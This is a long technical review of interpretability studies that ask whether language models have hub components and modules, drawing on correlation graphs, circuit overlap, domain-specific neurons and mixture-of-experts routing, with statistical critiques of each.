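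The comparison favours the graph, because 768 channels have 294,528 distinct correlations but only 768 average activations. Correlations also reflect how activity changes during a text, which an average leaves out. The result shows that the correlations between channels are related to how hard a text is for the model, but it doesn't show that hubs are involved.

### The same hubs in every text

To look for hubs, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 channels with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in every text. This overlap can't be chance, because two random sets of 50 would share only about three channels in the smaller model, which has 896. Zheng and colleagues describe the stable hubs as a default network, like the connectivity pattern that persists in human brains across tasks.

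They then set 1% of the channels in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU. Removing random channels lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the channels with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs lowered accuracy the most in all five models.

| Model size (parameters) | Drop in MMLU accuracy without hubs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% |
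| 1.5 billion | 57.5% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% |

These drops must be relative. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a loss of 69.8 percentage points would take the largest model below that unless it had started near 95%. Zheng and colleagues' other results imply that the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at about 60%. Losing 57.5% of that leaves about 25%, so without its hubs this model probably did no better than chance. The larger models may show bigger drops only because they started with higher scores.

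A model's performance can fall to chance either because it no longer combines information or because it no longer produces sensible text at all, so the fall alone does not show that the damage is selective.

The evidence on variable content is mixed. The average graphs for ten MMLU subjects were very similar, with correlations above 0.9, but more closely related subjects had more similar graphs. Mathematics, physics and engineering had almost the same graph (above 0.98), while all three were less like law (below 0.95). Zheng and colleagues also found one channel in the smallest model that affected 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences, and they present it as a specialist. Nothing suggests that the stable hubs carry the differences between subjects.

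### How one token can create a hub

Suppose two channels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, except at one token where both jump to a value v. On average, their correlation over n tokens is then

r = v² / (v² + n)

If both channels reach 100 at one of 256 tokens, their correlation is 10,000/10,256, or about 0.975, even though they are unrelated at the other 255. The table gives the correlation for values other than 100, for the shortest and longest texts that Zheng and colleagues used.

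| Value at the shared token | r over 256 tokens | r over 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.91 |

A few such channels are enough to produce stable hubs. In a hypothetical network of 896 otherwise independent channels, ten jump to 100 at the first token of every 256-token text. Two ordinary channels have an absolute correlation of about 0.05 by chance, so an ordinary channel's absolute correlations add up to about 45. Each of the ten has a total of about 53, because its correlations with the other nine are nearly 1. The same ten channels would therefore be the top hubs in every text.

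Real massive activations behave like this, since they occur at the first token and in fixed channels. Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their correlations and don't compare the hubs with known outlier channels. Their removal test doesn't separate the two either. In the smallest model, removing 1% of the channels means removing only nine. Zeroing seven or fewer outlier channels can wreck a model, so the collapse could be due to a few outlier channels among those nine.

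Two facts count against this explanation. First, nearly 40 stable hubs is far more than the usual number of outlier channels, though in short texts even a shared value of 20 creates a strong correlation. Second, in the 14-billion-parameter model, removing the highest-activation channels did only about half as much damage as removing the hubs. If the hubs were the channels with the largest values, the damage should have been the same. The two sets must therefore differ, although a ranking by activation could miss channels with large negative values.

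A few changes to the experiment would settle much of this. The simplest is to leave out the first token and any other token with a massive activation. Researchers could also correlate ranks instead of values, which would reduce the correlation produced by a single shared spike over 256 tokens from 0.975 to about 0.01. A third option is to replace each hub's activation with its average, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues did with massive activations. A loss of accuracy would then be evidence that the hubs carry information.

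### Networks found with brain-imaging software

The same doubt applies to studies that borrow independent component analysis from brain imaging. This method treats the recorded activity as a mixture of hidden signals and separates them so that they are as independent as possible. The units that contribute most to one signal form a functional network. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the outputs of all the MLPs in three models. In GPT-2 these outputs have 9,216 coordinates, one for each channel in each of twelve layers.

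Yiheng Liu and colleagues extracted ten networks from one set of texts and looked for them in others, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 20%. GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, but the largest model, with six billion parameters, had only 19, which is little evidence that its networks recur. They suggest that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten networks are too few to capture them.

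After GPT-2 was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, removing its ten networks, which contain less than 2% of the coordinates, lowered its accuracy from 86% to 56%. Removing 15% of the coordinates at random lowered it only to 85%. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the networks lowered accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive from 84% to zero. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

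Independent component analysis may be especially sensitive to outliers because it looks for signals whose distribution is far from normal, and a channel with one enormous spike has such a distribution. *FNF* (2026) uses a version of the method to test whether two language models belong to the same family. The networks it finds work as a fingerprint because each family has its own. Outlier channels could also work as a fingerprint if fine-tuned models inherit them.

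### Triangles by construction

Correlations also create extra triangles, as they do in graphs of cortical thickness, and removing the outliers would not change that. If unit A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C is at least 0.28. If B and C have nothing in common beyond what they share with A, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A cut-off of 0.5 would then connect all three units in a triangle, even though only two of its sides reflect a direct relationship.

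Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 100 units, connected each pair with 10% probability, and let activity spread through the network for 300 time steps with random noise. Then they linked the most strongly correlated pairs, using as many links as there were real connections.

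| Graph | Clustering | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections | 0.108 | 2.16 |
| Correlations | 0.236 | 2.31 |

The correlation graph has a small-world index of 2.04, although the wiring is completely random. The 54-region human brain network mentioned earlier, also built from correlations, happens to have the same index. In most of Hlinka and colleagues' other simulations, the index was above 1, and it usually rose as they kept fewer links.

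Correlation graphs can show small-world structure even when the units in them are not connected. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore found such structure in correlations between independent processes. *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks* (2012) reports that graphs made from independent random signals are more clustered than ordinary random graphs, especially when they have few links.

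One remedy is to change the measure. Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks*, subtract the correlation that an indirect path would produce:

r(B, C given A) = [r(B, C) − r(A, B) × r(A, C)] / √[(1 − r(A, B)²)(1 − r(A, C)²)]

In the example with 0.64, this value is zero, so the triangle no longer counts. Masuda and colleagues also found in brain scans that a region's ordinary clustering rises with its connectivity, so hubs in correlation graphs tend to look clustered whatever their function.

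The other remedy is a null model that generates random correlation matrices instead of rewiring links. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) applied such a model to five real correlation matrices. By a standard weighted measure, all five were significantly less clustered than the random matrices.

### Small worlds of attention heads

Huang and colleagues' graphs of attention heads, which link heads whose queries vary together across questions, avoid the first-token problem. They recorded the queries only while the model was generating its answer. Their small-world index uses global efficiency instead of path length:

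S = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

The random graphs are rewired versions that keep each head's degree. The index ranged from 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 in Qwen3-14B. On both sets of reasoning questions that Huang and colleagues tried, models that predicted the answers better always had a higher index.

Larger models also had a higher index, and size explains the ranking just as well as reasoning does. A second comparison holds size constant by following Pythia-6.9B through training. The model's index on the harder questions rose from 0.46 to 1.19 as its predictions improved. But many other things change during training, so this is still only a correlation.

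Rewired graphs don't reproduce the triangles that correlations create, so a small-world index between 1 and 2 is weak evidence. Hlinka's random wiring had a higher index, though it also had fewer links, which tends to raise the index. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* treats its graph measures of attention heads as secondary evidence because they depend on how researchers build the graph.

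Huang and colleagues' more useful finding is that the most important heads in Llama-3.2-3B tended not to be connector hubs. They divided the model's heads into modules and calculated a weighted participation coefficient for each head, which they call a bridge score. They then estimated each head's importance from how much a small change in its output would affect the model's predictions. Among the most important quarter of heads, 89% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. Important heads therefore kept most of their links within a few modules, whereas connector hubs in a core would spread their links across many.

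Important heads were also more likely than other heads to have an above-median share of their links inside their own module (49% compared with 24%). These figures imply that only about 30% of all heads were above the median. That proportion should be close to half unless many heads had exactly the same score.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by pruning, sparing heads with few links between modules. This worked better than rival methods, but the choice of heads doesn't seem to be the reason. When they removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a standard method, pruning all layers evenly gave a perplexity of 71. Using the scores to decide how much to prune from each layer and each head gave 53. Using them only for layers gave 58, and using them only for heads gave 98, worse than not using them at all. The evidence that heads with few links between modules are important therefore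 comes mainly from the estimates from one model.

### Graphs of learned features

Learned features are a less arbitrary choice of node than channels and are easier to interpret. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, took features from transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP using many features that are mostly inactive. They used 16,384 features per layer from two Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters) and recorded which features were active together over a million tokens.

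Deng and Jin report that both models share four properties with the cerebral cortex, at similar values: small-world structure, modules, hubs with very high degree, and a mismatch between the graph of activity and the graph of connections. Within modules, the graphs are also roughly fractal. Doubling the size of the boxes used to cover a module divides the number of boxes needed by about 2.5 (an exponent of 1.35).

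The match with the cortex is hard to interpret because the graphs may differ in density, and co-activation tends to create triangles in both models and brains. The small-world result would be much more convincing if it were compared with a null model that reproduces those triangles. Frequent features can also become hubs by chance. If one feature is active on 10% of a million tokens and another on 1%, they will be active together on about 1,000 tokens even if they are unrelated. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens will overlap with the second on only about ten. A high degree is therefore informative only if the links are corrected for how often each feature is active.

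Deng and Jin's hubs have an advantage over Zheng's because they have recognisable meanings, related to syntax or word forms for example, so their activity varies with the text. But each graph covers a single layer, so the hubs in it can't exchange information. Deng and Jin's analysis of links between layers is more relevant to a core. As depth increases, the coupling changes from directed to broadcast and then to focused. However, a layer can broadcast widely without doing so through a few hubs.

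Other feature studies provide better evidence of specialists than of hubs. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found groups of features that activate together for a concept, such as a country, or a relation, such as "capital city of". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one could make the model give the answer for a different concept or relation.

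Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, extended this approach to whole models. They grouped the features of Gemma2-2B into "parcels" by how they responded to many different tasks. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and found that 270 worked best, though an even finer division might work as well. The texts that most strongly activated a parcel were more similar to one another than to the texts for other parcels (0.64 compared with 0.43). Suppressing the parcels associated with an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones, which is the kind of selective damage caused by losing a specialized component rather than a hub.

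NeuroCogMap has a second graph, which links parcels in different layers when one writes in directions that the other reads. Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues use it to interpret correlations between parcels. In this graph, parcels for basic functions such as perception have more connections than those for abstract reasoning. This could make them candidate hubs, but if they lie mostly in early layers, they may have more connections partly because there are more later features to connect to.

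### The rich-club test

No study appears to have reported a rich-club coefficient for the co-activation graph of a language model. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a proposal for applying methods from network neuroscience to transformers, lists this measurement among eight tests for researchers to run. The test succeeds if the normalised rich-club coefficient is above 1 and the hubs overlap with the model's most important components more than chance predicts.

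On a correlation graph, the first condition is too easy to meet. The ten spiking channels in the earlier example would all be linked to one another at a cut-off of 0.9, which gives a raw coefficient of 1. If other channels had some links too, rewiring would scatter some of the hubs' links, and the normalised value would probably exceed 1. Outlier channels could also meet the second condition, because setting them to zero does so much damage. A better null model would shuffle each channel's values among the ordinary tokens, leave the tokens with massive activations in place, and recompute the correlations. Any rich club that appears in the real graph but not in the shuffled ones would need an explanation other than a shared spike.

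## Components that many tasks share and components that tasks keep apart

Researchers can interfere with a unit while the model performs a task and see what changes, instead of correlating the activity of units. A task's circuit consists of the components that matter for it and the connections between them. A component that appears in the circuits of many unrelated tasks is a candidate hub, and circuits that barely overlap are candidate modules. Some studies find that unrelated tasks share most of their components, and others find that they share very few. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies compare components of different sizes.

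### How researchers find a circuit

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, use a typical method. In one of their tasks, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb. Its score, m, is the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. A corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", calls for the opposite answer. The search then has five steps:

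1. Run the model on both inputs and record what every component outputs.
2. Run it on the original input again, but replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the corrupted run. The change in m is that connection's effect.
3. Rank all connections by the size of their effects and keep the top n.
4. Run the model on the original input with corrupted signals on every connection outside the top n, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.
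5. Choose the smallest n that preserves enough of it.

The measure in step 4 is called faithfulness:

F = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything corrupted) / (m of the full model − m with everything corrupted)

If the full model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, then F is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. Hanna and colleagues required an F of at least 0.85.

Step 2 needs a separate run for each connection, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

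effect ≈ (corrupted output − original output) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which m changes with the signal. A component therefore scores highly only if its output differs between the two inputs and the answer depends on that difference. This avoids one problem with setting outputs to zero. A massive activation has almost the same value in both runs, so swapping them changes almost nothing.

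### Overlap by chance

If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a model's components, then on average 10% of each circuit's members also belong to the other. Most studies report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared components by the number that are in either circuit. For two random subsets that each contain a fraction p of the components, it is about

J = p / (2 − p)

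With p = 10%, chance gives a J of 0.053. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and two circuits have 100 each. The probability that they share exactly k is

C(100, k) × C(900, 100 − k) / C(1,000, 100)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average is 10 shared components, with a standard deviation of about 3. Sharing 20 would be very unlikely by chance, although the Jaccard index would still be only 0.11. A low index can therefore be strong evidence of sharing, especially between small circuits.

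### Heads that several tasks reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that tasks share components. It compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In the first, the model reads a text that mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and should answer "Matthew". In the second, the model reads a list of three coloured objects and should give the colour of the one it is asked about.

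Both circuits begin with heads, some of them induction heads, that detect a repetition of either Robert's name or the object in the question. Both end with mover heads, which copy a token from earlier in the text into the answer. The circuits differ in the middle step. In the names task, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In the colours task, other heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about.

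The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. An intervention gave further evidence that the parts work together in both tasks. GPT2-Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because its inhibition heads sent a confused signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the names circuit.

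Merullo and colleagues had chosen the colours task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to that of the names task. The circuit for another task, predicting which years could follow a given year, had 18 components. Only three of these were also used in the names task and four in the colours task, and the shared components included induction heads. In a task about capital cities, four of the seven heads that copied the answer were also used in the names and colours tasks, but the earlier steps relied on different components.

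Tasks also seemed to share fewer heads in larger models. The names and colours tasks shared five of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each answer in GPT2-Large, but none in GPT2-XL. Several of the GPT2-XL heads still worked as mover heads in both tasks, so a larger model may have more heads available for the same job. In newer models, *Weight Patching* (2026) found little overlap among the most important heads for six instruction-following tasks, although the models processed the tasks in similar stages.

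### The MLPs in every circuit

Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test the form of language, such as the plural of an invented word, and five test its use, such as tracking which box holds an apple. Each circuit contained about 0.7% to 3% of the model's connections. The median Jaccard index between the circuits for two tasks was 0.11, roughly ten times the value expected by chance. Circuits for two form tasks overlapped only slightly more (0.15), so there was no sign of a single language network like the one many neuroscientists describe in people.

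Every MLP was in every circuit. Most of the connections common to all the circuits ran from one MLP to another, and they spanned the full depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" and suggest that it is the main source of overlap. They report that leaving out the backbone cut every circuit by at least half but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if half of every circuit were common to all of them, no two circuits could have an index below 0.33. Hanna and colleagues may have left out more than the connections that all circuits share.

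The backbone shares some features with a connective core. MLPs make up only a few percent of a model's attention heads and MLPs combined, they connect to one another, and every task uses them. But an MLP can't collect information from different parts of a text unless attention heads bring it there first. An MLP is also such a large node that tasks can use the same one without sharing neurons. If an MLP has 10,000 neurons and each task needs ten of them, chosen at random, the MLP will appear in every circuit, but only about one pair of tasks in a hundred will have a neuron in common. The thalamus poses the same problem in brain graphs.

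Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this by finding circuits at both scales. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

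They asked whether a task's circuit covers most of what each example uses, and whether removing it harms that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The table gives results for two ways of scoring units: a refined version of attribution patching, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal.

| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit covered | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
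|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | attribution | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | relevance | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | attribution | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | relevance | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs is stable from one example to the next, but removing it damages other tasks almost as much as its own. Removing a circuit of neurons damages its own task much more than other tasks, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for other examples.

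The large units overlap so much partly because there are few MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is 23 units. With attribution scoring, more than 93% of the units in the Gemma circuits were MLPs. Any two sets of 21 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 16, whatever the tasks are. A fair estimate of chance overlap would therefore use random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs as each circuit, which is how Li and Subramani chose random sets for their removal tests.

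The scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. With attribution scoring, circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an index of 0.23. A unit that appears to be a hub under one method may therefore not appear under the other.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 units: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which gave the start marker 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. They are the most interesting candidates for a core, but Li and Subramani did not test what information they pass on. In separate tests on pairs of tasks, removing the units that both circuits shared did more damage than removing the rest, except on the addition task. This looks like general damage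 rather than the selective damage expected from losing a core.

### Graphs of features

Li and Subramani found that in Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific to their tasks as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more stable between examples. Using features therefore did not avoid the faults of both scales.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a related method, the attribution graph, in 2025. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the graph as tracing how the features in each layer affect later features and the model's output for one input. A feature with many links in one graph may be important only for that input. To count as a hub of the model, it would have to have many links in the graphs for many different inputs.

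Researchers have begun to calculate degree and centrality on these graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) counts each node's incoming and outgoing links, measures the graph's density, and calculates PageRank, which ranks a node highly if other important nodes link to it. It uses these measures as signs of failure, to study why models give wrong answers when given retrieved documents, rather than to test for a core.

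The most detailed degree counts come from a model of cell biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced the effects of 4,065 features in one layer on the next three layers. The median feature had 284 links and the largest had 2,138. Only 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. These figures imply that those 72 had between 5% and 11% of all the links, a moderate concentration. The study calls such hubs bottlenecks through which information must flow, but a high degree doesn't show that there is no other route. Since all the traced features are in one layer, the counts also can't show whether the hubs form a rich club.

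### Neurons that separate by domain

The strongest evidence of separation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 about physical reasoning and 9 about social reasoning. These domains correspond to four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain.

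Each task consisted of pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as a calm lake and a ploughed field in a question about reflecting sunlight. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that most supported the correct answer to each task. They compared these sets at several cut-offs. The last column of the table gives the index for two random sets of the same size.

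| Neurons kept per task | Index within a domain | Index between domains | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At the 0.1% cut-off, tasks from the same domain overlap more than four times as much as tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

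But tasks from different domains still overlap about 60 times as much as chance predicts. Each task's set in these models has between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, and two tasks from different domains typically share about 75 to 150 of them, where random choice would give one to three. Some of this excess must come from the concentration of important neurons in the middle and later layers. The separation between domains also weakens as the sets are enlarged. When each set includes 5% of neurons, tasks from the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks from different domains. The models therefore have specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and a larger, more widely shared population below them.

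Han and colleagues also tested the neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of each problem. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9%, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
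| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The replacement also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which makes the drops larger. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop shrank from 32.9% to 8.0% within formal reasoning and from 14.9% to 1.8% within physical reasoning. The drops on other domains shrank too, so the separation remained, but the model apparently still performed fairly well without these neurons.

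Similar wording could explain some of the grouping. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, and three of the eight language tasks are variants of agreement between words like "this" and the following noun. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, and none of these measures recovered the domains as well as the neurons did (the best scored 0.39). After they controlled for prompt similarity, being in the same domain still predicted overlap, though much less strongly with the whole-sentence measure than with the other three. These controls don't cover similarity between the answers. The scores come from the last token before the answer, where neurons that promote numbers would naturally recur in arithmetic tasks.

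A second control used the small GPT-2, which solves the language tasks but almost none of the others. It showed much weaker separation, mostly between language and everything else. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules depend on the model's ability to solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, so attribution patching probably had little difference to measure.

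This study and the one by Hanna and colleagues disagree about whether language tasks form a group. Hanna and colleagues compared connections in smaller models, and their five tasks about form were more varied. They also found a grouping with a different test, running the model on one task with only another task's circuit intact. Circuits for tasks about form worked slightly better on other tasks about form (a median faithfulness of 0.11) than on tasks about use, and circuits for tasks about use likewise worked better on other tasks about use. All of these scores were low, so a circuit from one task was rarely enough for another.

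Bhandari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Han's, because their groups of skills did not match standard cognitive categories however heavily they pruned the models. They used larger components, older models and skill labels attached to test questions, any of which could make a division between neurons harder to detect. They also calculated participation coefficients, which varied widely. Some components were linked mainly to their own group, and others to many groups. Links in their graph represent shared skills, so a high coefficient shows only that a component has general uses.

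Neither study can locate a connective core. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, not attention heads. They identified neurons that serve two or more domains and plotted which layers contain them, but did not report the effect of removing only those neurons. That small shared group would be the natural place to look for a core among neurons.

### Modules that no single neuron shows

Two tasks can also use the same neurons without interfering with each other. Suppose a network tracks two quantities, a and b, and one neuron's activity is a + b while another's is a − b. Silencing either neuron damages the record of both quantities. But the sum of the two activities depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b, so either can be removed without affecting the other. The modules in this network are directions in the space of activity, each spread over both neurons.

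In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such modules in small recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks. They concentrated on two tasks with little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Their score is high when removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. They tried assigning whole neurons to tasks, and also tried first rotating the activity space or applying a more flexible linear transformation to it.

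| Neurons' activation function | Whole neurons | After rotation | After a linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks seem to have no modules when researchers remove whole neurons, but show fairly clear ones after a change of coordinates. A low modularity score for neurons is therefore weak evidence against modules, and overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that their tasks share a computation.

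The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained a transformation to separate grammar from meaning, then checked which sentences were closest together in each part. Sentences tended to be near their paraphrases in the meaning part and near sentences with the same structure in the grammar part. The separation worked much better after a rotation or linear transformation than with whole channels. The abstract describes the result as a separation under ablation, but the main test on language models compared sentences without removing anything. It shows that information about grammar and meaning can be separated, but not that the model processes them separately.

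### The same heads in a different task

Heads that two tasks share may still play different roles in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that a head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each. When the prompting style changed but the task did not, 73% of the heads that represented the task stayed the same, and so did their outputs.

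Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) studied this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using tasks that give the model the same information. Each prompt lists whether there is a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and only the question differs. One question asks whether both links on the path from A through B to C are present, and the other asks whether the direct link from A to C is present.

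They selected three heads at different depths and nudged each head's output up and down by a fixed amount. The influence of one component on a later one is

influence = (response to the upward nudge − response to the downward nudge) / (2 × size of the nudge)

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third was 0.011 for the path question and 0.024 for the direct-link question. Its influence on the second head changed from −0.015 to almost zero. The pattern of influence also changed with the question in the four other models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

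In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett edited the model's activations instead of the written question. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B about the first fact and added a vector to the activations of an early layer. The vector represented the difference between asking about the second fact and asking about the first. Both models answered as if the question were about the second fact. Counting edits in both directions, this worked on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. Random edits of the same kind changed no answers.

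The later two heads switched as well. The second fact's share of the influence on the third head's output rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. These heads carry variable content, unlike an attention sink or a massive activation. But each contributes very little alone, since restoring either head's unedited output while leaving the edit in place reversed less than 2% of the change in the models' preference between the two answers. If a core carries this information, it must involve many more heads.

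It is also debatable whether the heads changed roles. A head whose one job is to pass on the relevant fact would still respond to different facts in different tasks. The changes in influence are better evidence for a new role, because the same nudge had different effects on later components. Mohapatra and Bassett also compared influence with importance, which they measured by replacing a component's output with its average. The pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance in all four models they compared, but only when the comparison included a point in the residual stream that dominates the importance scores. With the three heads alone, the result held in two models and reversed in the other two.

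### Integration or generic work

A component can appear in many circuits because it combines information for many purposes, or because every task needs the same routine work, such as copying a token into the answer or producing a valid answer in the required format. The second explanation fits attention sinks well, and also mover heads, which recur in tasks whose answers the model can copy from the text. The role of the shared MLPs is less clear, though Li and Subramani suggest that they may retrieve stored knowledge and turn tokens into a useful form.

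Tasks can share components because their answers have the same format, which is especially easy to overlook. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some of the heads that weigh evidence in a symbolic task also affected the answers when the task was in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so according to the paper, the heads might be shared because they combine evidence or because they handle that kind of answer.

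Mohapatra and Bassett's two questions offer a way to distinguish these explanations. The path question requires combining two facts and the direct-link question requires only one, but both use the same text and the same form of answer. If a head integrates information, replacing its output with an average should harm answers to the path question more. The harm should be about equal if the head only handles the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett made this kind of replacement for both questions, but their main results compare the relative importance of components and don't show which question's answers were harmed more. A fair test would also have to account for the path question being harder, for example by adding a one-fact question that is equally difficult for the model.

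## Shared and heavily used experts in mixture-of-experts models

MLPs may appear in every task's circuit only because they are large nodes. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into many experts and run only a few per token, so researchers can count how often each expert runs and remove experts one at a time. Designers make some experts run for every token, while others turn out to be indispensable without being designed for that role.

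### How a router selects experts

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, describe the usual method. Each layer has a router, which holds one vector e for every expert. The router multiplies the token's vector x by each e and converts the results into positive scores that add up to 1:

s_i = softmax(x · e_i)

The K experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs E(x) to the residual stream, weighted by their scores:

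x → x + sum over the selected experts of s_i × E_i(x)

If the scores of four experts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and K is 2, the layer adds 0.5 times the first expert's output and 0.3 times the second's. It doesn't run the other two experts for that token.

DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai and colleagues wanted them to hold knowledge needed for all tokens, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Their 16-billion-parameter model has two shared experts and 64 routed experts in nearly every layer, of which six routed experts run for each token. If routing were even, each routed expert would handle 6/64, or 9.4%, of tokens, while each shared expert handles 100%.

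The table gives the settings of four models that researchers often study, from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026).

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Even share of tokens | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 0 |

Without some pressure to spread the tokens, a router can settle on a few experts early in training and leave the rest untrained. Dai and colleagues add a penalty to prevent this:

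balance loss = α × sum over experts of f × P

Here f is an expert's share of the tokens divided by the even share, P is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An expert that gets three times the even share has an f of 3, so training pushes its scores down three times as hard as those of an expert with an even share.

Load remains very uneven even with the penalty. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite with and without it and measured how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average. The excess was 6.14 times the average without the penalty and 2.48 times with it, so the busiest expert still handled about 3.5 times its even share, or roughly a third of all tokens, when the penalty was used.

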